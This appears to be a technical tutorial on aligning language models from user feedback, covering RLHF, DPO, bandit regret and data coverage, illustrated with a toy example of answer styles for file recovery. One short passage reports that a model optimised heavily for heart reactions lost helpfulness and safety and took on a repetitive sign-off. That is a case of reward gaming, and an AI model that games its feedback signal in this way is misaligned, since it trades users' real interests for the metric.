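# Online Learning and Offline Training for Aligning Language Models from User Feedback

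## User feedback, offline training and online updates

Aligning a language model from user feedback means adjusting its parameters to make responses people judge well more probable and responses they judge badly less probable. In offline training, a developer collects the judgments once and trains on that fixed set. With online updates, the developer trains in rounds and gathers each round's feedback on responses from the latest version of the model. A hybrid schedule starts with offline training and continues with online updates, under stated rules for when to switch and how to mix old data with new. Offline training is inexpensive and does not expose anyone to a partly trained model, but its data covers only responses that earlier models gave. Online updates collect the missing feedback, but people have to read the new responses to provide it.

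### Policies, prompts and responses

A prompt, written $x$, is the text a model receives: a question, plus whatever conversation came before it. A response $y$ is the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produces. The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. It picks tokens one at a time, so, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it, the probability of a whole response is a product over its $T$ tokens:

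$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training from feedback begins at a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to imitate example answers written by people.

A toy example makes the formulas easy to check. Someone asks an assistant how to recover a deleted file, and the assistant can answer in three styles. The terse answer names a menu item. The explained answer adds a sentence on why that works. The guided answer gives step-by-step instructions and a warning not to save anything else to the disk first. The reference policy gives these answers probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose their rewards, meaning their true value to users, are 0, 1 and 2. The developer never sees these rewards, only feedback that depends on them.

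### Kinds of feedback

Thumbs and emoji reactions are rare, and each rates a single response without showing whether a different one would have been better. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used an even rarer signal, a heart that users left on roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They chose it partly because it correlated with whether users came back. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of that user being active in the second week.

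A choice between two responses shows which one the person preferred. Most of these choices come from hired raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, relied on about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, and the paper concedes that they may have misread what the user wanted.

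An edit, where the user rewrites the response, gives more information per item because it pairs a version the user accepts with the one they did not. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists edits among the ways people and models interact. It also describes work that replaces the people with simulated users, which guide a draft toward a target text at much lower cost.

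Users also give feedback in follow-up messages. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The paper's method compares the probability the model gives each token in the original answer with and without seeing that complaint. Training then lowers the probability of the tokens that the complaint made less likely. Follow-ups are far more common than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. But much of this feedback reflects only the user's own preferences. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that doesn't show the first recipe was bad. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya,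 Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify critical follow-ups, and it judged that 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

Researchers still disagree about whether users' follow-ups are good enough to train on. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of follow-ups helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the scoring is at fault. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. When they had planted the error themselves, a small model repaired 77.9% of answers with the comment and 42.7% without it. On real conversations, they looked at cases where only the revision with the comment fixed a larger model's problem, and an LLM judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. The planted-error result is firmer, because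 on real conversations the automatic check for a successful fix matched human annotators' judgments only weakly. Neither result settles whether follow-ups are good enough to train on, because a comment that helps repair one answer may still teach a model little about other answers.

### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices, a developer needs a formula that links them to rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

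$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The guided answer has reward 2 and the terse one 0, so users pick the guided answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. They pick the explained answer over the terse one with probability 0.73. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to all three rewards would leave them unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether the answers are good in absolute terms.

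The model predicts that raters will sometimes disagree. If two raters independently compare the guided response with the terse one, they give the same verdict with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, about 79%. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is what a constant reward gap of about 1.6 would produce. The formula assumes that each response has one reward shared by everyone, so it cannot represent systematic disagreement and treats the vegan's preferences as noise.

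### The objective and its optimum

The obvious goal would be to maximise expected reward. Developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, as in the statement by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

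KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence (in papers that use $\eta$, it usually stands for $1/\beta$). Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the estimated reward is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

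This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

We can see why by solving the first equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

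| Style | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Explained | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Guided | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

For $\beta = 1$ the three weights are $0.6$, $0.3e$ and $0.1e^2$, which sum to $Z = 2.15$. The optimal policy therefore gives the worst answer $0.6/2.15 \approx 28\%$ of the time. This results from the choice of $\beta$, since the calculation involves no estimation error. The optimal policy scores $\log 2.15 = 0.77$ on the objective, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy. A policy that always gave the guided answer would score $2 - \log 10 = -0.30$, which is worse than no training.

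### Two ways to use a fixed set of preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preferences in two stages. The first stage trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the logged pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, so the score differences come to match the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In the second stage, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the KL-regularised objective. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and the second stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters give no more feedback once the reward model is trained, but it continues to score the policy's responses, including kinds that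 no rater saw.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. Turned around, the closed-form optimum expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how far training has raised the log-probability of a response. The loss on one logged pair is then

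$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

The values in the table above match the algebra: at $\beta = 1$, $\log(0.343/0.1) - \log(0.2785/0.6)$ is 2.0, the true reward gap between guided and terse. Basic DPO never generates responses during training; it only reweights the ones in the log. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of both methods, warns that DPO can perform poorly when the log has poor coverage, meaning that it doesn't represent well the responses a good policy would give.

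### Three meanings of "online"

Standard RLHF is online by one common definition and offline by another, because "online" is used for three properties of a training schedule that can vary independently.

Data are on-policy when the policy being trained generated them, and off-policy otherwise. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how far off-policy the data were. A copy of the model generated the responses, and every $s$ training steps the experimenters updated the copy to match the model in training. At $s = 1$ the responses always came from the current model, and at $s = \infty$ the copy never changed. A fixed reward model or an automatic answer checker scored all the responses, so changing $s$ added no new human judgment.

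Online learning does not always require fresh human labels. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, call learning online when the current policy's responses get immediate feedback from any available source, whether a person, a reward model or another language model. By that definition, the second stage of RLHF is always online. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "online RLHF" for systems that gather people's preferences on new outputs in real time, which excludes RLHF with a frozen reward model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, note that the online and offline methods they compare draw on the same set of preference pairs.

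Theorists mostly assume new human labels during training. In the online protocol of Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, each round generates two responses, collects a human preference between them, and adds the result to the dataset. This is rare in practice. Guo and colleagues call human labels at every step prohibitively expensive and use a large language model as the annotator. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model is usually trained on fixed batches of preferences and then guides the online phase. Even methods that do relabel tend to work batch by batch, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, note that such methods are strictly only "partially online". A guarantee that assumes a new human label each round does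 not automatically carry over to a run that uses a frozen reward model, because new scores from that model contain no new information about people.

Methods also differ in whether real users receive the responses being tested. When hired raters judge the responses, a bad one doesn't reach someone who needed a good answer. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues can update the model after every user message, which would make users part of the training loop. However, they tested this continual adaptation on simulated users and used logged conversations for the rest of their work.

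| Method | Who generated the responses | Fresh human labels during training | Real users receive the responses on trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | The reference policy or another model, beforehand | No | No |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | The policy in training | No; the reward model scores them | No |
| Periodic retraining | The latest policy, once per cycle | Yes, in large batches between trainings | Only if users supply the labels |
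| Online DPO, as in Guo and colleagues | The policy in training, at every step | No; a language model labels them | No |
| Live training on users | The policy now in service | Yes, from the users | Yes |

Periodic retraining is the loosest of these categories. The InstructGPT paper describes collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, using them to train a new reward model, and then training a new policy. It adds, however, that most of its comparisons came from the earlier supervised models.

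### The decision

Someone planning a hybrid schedule has to decide what to learn from the log, when to start updating, and how much loss of reward to accept for users in the meantime. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests learning general preferences from the log, then adapting to a particular user from that user's own ratings. The toy case shows why the timing is hard. Ten thousand logged answers from the reference policy include about a thousand in the guided style, which is actually the best. If users leave thumbs at the rate in Google's logs, there will be 60 thumbs in all and perhaps six on guided answers. Waiting for more thumbs means keeping the reference policy longer, and it delivers an average reward of 0.5 per answer when 2 is possible. Theorists call the sum of such losses over rounds regret.

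Moving early can also harm real users. Han and colleagues trained models to earn more hearts and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live traffic. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts raised their rate by 28%, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety than the model without that weight. Too much optimisation for hearts could also produce a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" Whoever sets the schedule has to decide in advance how much of this users will put up with, and for how many rounds.

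## Writing the feedback problem as a bandit

Bandit theory gives developers a precise way to describe what happens when a user asks a question and reacts to the answer. They need this description to measure how much users lose under a schedule. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by playing it, so finding the best machine means spending some money on worse ones.

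### One exchange as one round

In a contextual bandit, the player also sees some information, the context, before choosing. An exchange between a user and an assistant becomes one round:

1. A user sends a prompt $x_t$. This is the context. Most of the theory assumes that prompts arrive independently from one fixed distribution.
2. The model draws a response $y_t$ from its current policy. The response is the action, which bandit papers also call an arm.
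3. The user reacts to that response, and the developer records the reaction as a number $r_t$, such as 1 for approval and 0 otherwise.
4. The developer adds the prompt, response and reaction to the data and may update the policy before the next round.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) writes the feedback problem as a contextual bandit for absolute ratings, treating each rating as a noisy measurement of the response's true reward.

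Step 3 makes this a bandit problem. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), every available action has a loss in each round, but the learner (the procedure that picks actions and updates the policy) observes only the loss of the action it picked.

The protocol also assumes that every round produces a reaction, but most answers get no thumbs up or down. At the 0.6% rate that Nam and colleagues found at Google, collecting 1,000 ratings takes roughly 170,000 answers. A poor answer is a loss to the user whether or not they rate it, so a developer who counts only the rated answers understates the total loss more than a hundredfold.

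### Two responses at a time

When the feedback is a choice between two responses, the matching model is the dueling bandit. In each round, the learner picks two options and observes only which one won. Each pair has a fixed probability that one beats the other. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) introduced the model at a conference in 2009, with a journal version in 2012. Its main example was a search engine choosing the best of $K$ ranking methods for a new customer. The engine can't measure the absolute value of a page of results, but it can mix the results of two methods on one page and see whose links people click.

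*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added the context. In each round, the learner sees the context, picks two actions and observes the winner. Each round has its own table of win probabilities, which the learner never sees. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this setup to language models, where the context is a prompt, the two actions are two responses, and the winner is the response a person prefers. Offline training fits the same description, except that all the rounds took place before training began.

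### Three styles and a log

From here on, A, B and C are the terse, explained and guided answer styles from the file-recovery example. Users approve of A 50% of the time, B 60% and C 70%. These rates replace the earlier rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The developer doesn't know the approval rates but has a log of 1,000 responses from the reference policy, which now favours terse answers even more. The log contains 800 responses in style A, 190 in style B and 10 in style C.

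Cumulative regret adds up, over $T$ rounds, the gap in expected reward between the best response to each prompt and the response that the learner gave:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r(x_t, y_t^*) - r(x_t, y_t) \,\big]$$

Here $y_t^*$ is the best response to $x_t$, and $r$ is the true approval rate. Always playing A for 1,000 rounds has a regret of $1{,}000 \times (0.70 - 0.50) = 200$ approvals. Playing the three styles equally often has a regret of $333 \times 0.20 + 333 \times 0.10 + 0$, or about 100. Regret uses the true rates, so even if A happened to collect 540 approvals in 1,000 rounds, its regret would still be 200.

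The log already contains a regret of 179 approvals ($800 \times 0.20 + 190 \times 0.10$), which no schedule can undo. Offline training on the log adds no regret, but the resulting policy starts to accumulate regret as soon as users receive its answers.

### Regret for a pair of responses

A dueling round shows two responses, so a developer has to decide how to charge for both. Liu and colleagues give the regret of one round as

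$$R_t = P(y_t^* \succ y_t) + P(y_t^* \succ y_t') - 1$$

which is zero only when the best response would do no better than break even against each of the two shown. The strong regret of Yue and colleagues is the same quantity, and so, after a change of scale, is the regret that Dudík and colleagues use. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Liu and colleagues also write it in terms of rewards, as $r(y_t^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}[r(y_t) + r(y_t')]$.

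The two versions of regret increase together but differ in size. Approval rates alone don't determine how people would choose between two styles, so this example assumes that the rates also serve as Bradley-Terry rewards. C then beats A 55% of the time and B 52.5% of the time. Showing A next to B has a regret of $0.55 + 0.525 - 1 = 0.075$ in the preference version and $0.70 - 0.55 = 0.15$ in the reward version. When the gaps are small, preference regret is about half of reward regret. When they are large, preference regret still can't exceed 1, but reward regret can. Anyone comparing regret figures from two papers has to check which version each one uses.

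Yue and colleagues also define a weak regret, which compares the best option with only the better of the two shown. If a user sees A and C, the strong regret is 0.05 and the weak regret is zero. The weak version suits a product whose users read both answers and keep the one they like. It understates the harm if reading a bad answer wastes their time.

Some theoretical work counts regret for only one of the two responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an online algorithm in which the learned policy supplies one response and the reference policy supplies the other, and regret covers only the first. Once the learned policy always chooses C, it adds no further regret, leaving aside the KL penalty that the paper's definition includes. But the reference policy's responses earn an average approval of only 0.521, so the pair still loses $0.70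 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.521) \approx 0.09$ per round, or about 90 approvals in 1,000 rounds, for as long as the comparisons continue. A bound on this kind of regret therefore doesn't limit what live users lose if they see both responses.

### Regret with the KL penalty

Most recent theory on language models measures regret on the penalised objective. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets up RLHF as a KL-regularised contextual bandit in offline, online and hybrid versions. It argues that this matches practice better than earlier theory did, because the best policy is then random, as a language model is. The definition in Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, is

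$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \,\big]$$

where $J$ is the objective given earlier, expected reward minus the KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises it. Counting the penalty can reverse the ranking of policies. The table uses the log's proportions (0.80, 0.19 and 0.01) as the reference policy and sets $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy for 1,000 rounds | Approvals lost | KL-regularised regret |
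|---|---|---|
| Always A | 200 | 55 |
| Reference policy | 179 | 12 |
| Penalised optimum (58% A, 37% B, 5% C) | 152 | 0 |
| All three equally | 100 | 39 |
| Always C | 0 | 293 |

The policy that users like best has by far the highest KL-regularised regret, because it always answers in a style that the reference policy almost never uses. The policy with no KL-regularised regret loses 152 approvals per 1,000. At $\beta = 0.01$ the conflict almost disappears, since the penalised optimum then gives C 99.9% of the time. So a small KL-regularised regret is good for users only if the penalty is weak enough that they like the penalised optimum.

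### The quality of the final policy

A developer may care only about the final policy, not the answers given during learning. The relevant measure is then simple regret, which Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, define as the gap between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm the learner recommends after $n$ rounds. They contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, patients are treated while the researchers learn, so each wrong choice does harm, and cumulative regret is the right measure. A face cream maker can test several formulas before selling one, so simple regret fits better because it measures only the final choice.

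Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. When a company learns from the people using its product, the quality of every response matters. They point out that ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers while keeping both acceptably good. If the company pays annotators instead, a bad response costs no more to label than a good one, and the aim is to get the best final policy from the fewest labels.

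Bubeck and colleagues proved that a tighter guarantee on cumulative regret forces a weaker one on simple regret. A learner with very low cumulative regret tries A and B only on the order of $\log n$ times, so it stays uncertain about them for longer. Its simple regret shrinks at best like a power of $1/n$, whereas playing all the arms equally makes simple regret shrink exponentially. In the example, 1,000 rounds of equal play lose 100 approvals and leave less than a 1% chance that B will look better than C. Always playing A loses 200 approvals and provides no information about B or C. However, the theorem concerns long runs. The same paper found that learners built for low cumulative regret can make the better recommendation when $n$ is small or moderate.

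The conflict between simple and cumulative regret remains when the bandit has contexts. *Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) studies problems where the best action beats the next best by a clear margin in every context. In these problems, an algorithm that halves simple regret relative to the best worst-case guarantee must, up to constants, incur double the corresponding cumulative regret. The paper's algorithm has a setting that trades one kind of regret against the other.

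For a product with a learning phase of $n$ rounds followed by $N$ answers from a fixed policy, the total loss to users is roughly

$$\mathrm{Reg}(n) + N \times (\text{simple regret after } n \text{ rounds})$$

If the developer wrongly settles on B, each later answer loses 0.10 approvals on average. After 1,000 such answers, the loss equals that of the whole equal-play phase, and after a million it reaches 100,000 approvals. With paid annotators, the developer pays for labels instead of losing approvals during equal play. More exploration is therefore worthwhile when the model will serve users for a long time after learning, even if live users supply the feedback. The exception is when some of the answers being tried could do serious harm, which a sum of approvals would not show.

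Paid labelling also lets the developer choose the prompts. In *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023) choose prompts where the value of the best response is most uncertain. They judge the final policy by how far it falls short of the best response on its worst prompt, rather than by its average gap. This matters when failures are rare. A policy that falls short by 0.20 on 1% of prompts and is perfect on the rest has an average gap of only 0.002, but a worst-prompt gap of 0.20.

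### More responses than anyone can try

Three styles are easy to test one by one, but there are too many possible responses to test this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ responses of 20 tokens, and most prompts never come up twice.

The usual remedy is to assume that a single function predicts the reward from features of the prompt and response, so that feedback on one answer also informs predictions about similar ones. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, fit such a function with a neural network. If users approve of numbered steps for recovering a file, the network can predict that they will like numbered steps for resetting a password. These predictions are less certain than the results of testing each response directly. The proofs of Wang and colleagues assume that the true reward function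 is among the candidates the learner considers. If it isn't, the learner can repeat the same error on every prompt that shares the misleading features.

Once the function exists, an algorithm must still find the best response. It cannot score all $10^{94}$ responses, so in practice a model proposes a few candidates. Liu and colleagues warn that several methods draw these candidates from a fixed policy, so those methods cannot find a good response that the policy never proposes.

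### Conversations

A bandit formulation assumes that a response has no effect on later prompts, which is not true in a conversation. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which is about choosing a model for each turn of a dialogue, notes that the turns separate into independent problems only if the user's later messages don't depend on what came before.

The common shortcut is to treat the conversation so far as one long prompt and train the model only on the last reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regressing the Relative Future* that this creates a mismatch, because the earlier turns in the data came from some other policy, but in use the model has to continue conversations that it shaped itself. For example, a log full of terse answers contains few messages like "step 3 didn't work", which a model that gives guided answers would often get.

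Feedback on single turns can also mislead. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe a chatbot that lacks the information for a good answer. Asking the user for details may be the best move, but a rater who sees only that turn can't tell whether the question will lead to a better answer. Their method compares whole conversations instead.

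Both papers replace the bandit with a Markov decision process, in which each response changes the state (here, the transcript) that the next one starts from. A bandit is the special case with a single step. Gao and colleagues branch a conversation at one turn, continue both versions to the end and train on the difference in final reward. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter one on long dialogues, although a language model played the user throughout. The need for a simulated user is the method's main drawback, since a live user can't continue the same conversation twice. The guarantee also requires wider coverage, since the training data must represent the conversations that a good policy would get into, as well as its responses.

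A less demanding option keeps the bandit and adds a second, slower one. In a simulated test in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), the slower bandit chose how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness for each type of user, and learned from user satisfaction after five turns. It beat policies that used the same weights for everyone. Some harmful replies looked acceptable when judged one turn at a time but still spoiled the conversation.

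### Late reactions and changing tastes

Users may react hours after an answer, or show by returning the following week that it helped. The bandit model can accommodate such delays fairly well. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) proves that a fixed delay adds to regret rather than multiplying it. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, allow delays to vary in the worst possible way, which adds a term to their regret bound that depends on the sum of the delays. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) covers comparisons that arrive after a random delay. However, the model has no feedback to learn from until the first reaction arrives, so if reactions take 100 rounds and it starts with A, it loses 20 approvals in the meantime.

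Changing tastes are a bigger problem, because they undermine the definition of regret. Suppose that after 500 rounds the approval rates of A and C swap. Over 1,000 rounds, each of the three styles would earn 600 approvals. A developer who used C throughout would have zero regret against the best fixed policy, but would earn 100 fewer approvals than by switching styles after round 500. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) distinguishes bandits with fixed rewards from those whose rewards drift or are set by an adversary. A learner that tracks drift has to discount old feedback, which leaves it with less data to learn from.

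Low regret before a change can also make recovery harder. In simulations in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (2024), a standard low-regret algorithm did well on a first task, but the data it collected left an error on the second task that didn't shrink. Choosing at random 10% of the time removed that error but kept the average regret from falling below a certain level. With the three styles, choosing at random that often would lose about 10 approvals per 1,000 rounds once the learner had found C.

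### Users who differ

C's 70% approval rate can be an average over two groups with opposite tastes. Suppose half the users are beginners, who approve of A 20% of the time and C 95%, and half are experts, who approve of A 80% of the time and C 45%. The averages are still 50% for A and 70% for C. If the policy can't tell the groups apart, always playing C has zero regret. If the context includes the user's experience, the best policy gives C to beginners and A to experts and gets 87.5% approval, so always playing C loses 175 approvals per 1,000 rounds. Adding user information to the context is therefore the natural fix, but it leaves the policy less feedback to learn from for each group.

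If the developer can't see what separates the groups, there may be no best response. Dudík and colleagues observe that a population's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank the styles A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can produce this, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

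Dudík and colleagues propose aiming for what they call a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy always exists. Wu and colleagues use a KL-regularised version and measure regret by how badly a policy does against its strongest opponent. In the circular case, the von Neumann winner uses each style a third of the time, so every user gets their favourite style in a third of answers and their least favourite in another third.

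## When logged feedback is enough

Logged feedback is enough when the log contains many responses like those a good policy would give. Theorists call this coverage, or concentrability. The log of 1,000 answers about file recovery covers styles A and B well, but it barely covers C, the style users like best, because the reference policy gave only ten answers in that style.

### What ten ratings can show

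Suppose the approval rates in the log equal the true ones: 50% for A, 60% for B and 70% for C. The standard error of a rate $p$ based on $n$ ratings is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.018 for A, 0.036 for B and 0.145 for C. A 95% interval for C runs from about 0.42 to 0.98, which includes the rates of both other styles, and C's lead over A is only 1.4 standard errors. So a developer can't conclude from this log that C is better than A. If the log were collected again with the same number of ratings, there would be about a 15% chance that C got five or fewer approvals from its ten answers and looked no better than A.

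More data of the same kind helps slowly. The developer would need about 2,100 answers from the reference policy before C's lead over A reached two standard errors, compared with about 140 if the three styles were equally common.

### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

A coverage coefficient compares how often a policy gives each response with how often the policy behind the log gave it. Two versions are common:

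$$C^{\pi}_{\infty} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first is the largest ratio, and the second is the average ratio over the policy's own responses. Both equal 1 for the reference policy. For a policy that always gives the same response, both equal 1 divided by that response's share of the log.

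| Policy | Largest ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Always B | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Always C | 100 | 100 |
| All three equally | 33 | 12 |
| Penalised optimum, β = 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

Guarantees differ in which policies the log has to cover. All-policy or global coverage requires a small coefficient for every policy training could produce, so the relevant figure here is 100. Local coverage requires a small coefficient only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. Single-policy coverage requires it only for the policy the developer hopes to match.

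The number of samples needed is proportional to the coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proved that a suitable method, given $N$ logged samples, falls short of a target with coefficient $C$ by at most about $\sqrt{C/N}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the target, the developer needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is roughly 2,100 if the target is B and 40,000 if it is C. When $C$ is at least 2, no method can do much better in the worst case. When the best response makes up more than half of the log, imitation works far better, because the chance of error from copying the most common response shrinks exponentially with $N$. In this log, however, imitation would choose A, which is the most common response but the worst of the three.

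The log has very good coverage of the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective, but that policy rarely gives C. A log can therefore be enough to optimise this objective without being enough to serve users well.

### Pessimism

Offline methods can protect themselves against thin data by scoring each response at its lower confidence limit instead of its observed average. This is called pessimism. The rule that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse picks the response with the highest value of

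$$\hat{r}(y) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2\,n_y}}$$

where $\hat{r}(y)$ is the observed approval rate, $n_y$ the number of ratings, $K$ the number of possible responses and $\delta$ the accepted risk of error. With $\delta = 1/1000$, A scores 0.43, B scores 0.45 and C scores 0.04. The rule picks B. That gains 0.10 over A, the most common style, and gives up the further 0.10 that C would have brought.

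In this example, picking the highest observed rate would do better than pessimism, since it finds C in about three logs out of four. But if the log also contained 20 rare styles that the reference policy tried once each, all with a true approval rate of 25%, at least one of them would almost certainly have an observed rate of 100%, and the simple rule would pick it. Pessimism would never pick such a style, because the penalty for having only one rating is larger than any possible rate. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the simple rule can lose nearly 0.3 in expected reward even when the best response makes up over 90% of the log. Language models produce many rare responses, so this second case is more realistic.

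However, a pessimistic method would not choose C until C's score passed B's, and that would take a log of about 25,800 answers in the same proportions. If the developer deploys the pessimistic choice, the new log will contain only B, so C will stay at ten ratings no matter how long the product runs.

### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Experiments such as those by Tang and colleagues found that online methods outperformed offline ones trained on the same preferences. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) attributed the gap to coverage. Their "online" method is RLHF with a frozen reward model, so neither it nor the offline methods get new human feedback. The methods differ in where they apply the KL penalty.

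Suppose a fourth style, D, tells the user to run an invented command. The reference policy never gives this response, so it never appears in the log. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of logged responses have changed relative to one another. Multiplying the probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so a policy that answers in style D 99% of the time can have the same loss as one that never does. Song and colleagues proved that the problem remains even if the reward that DPO implicitly learns is almost right in absolute terms for every logged response. If that reward is 0.01 too low for each of A, B and C, and $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, leaving 9.5% for D. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

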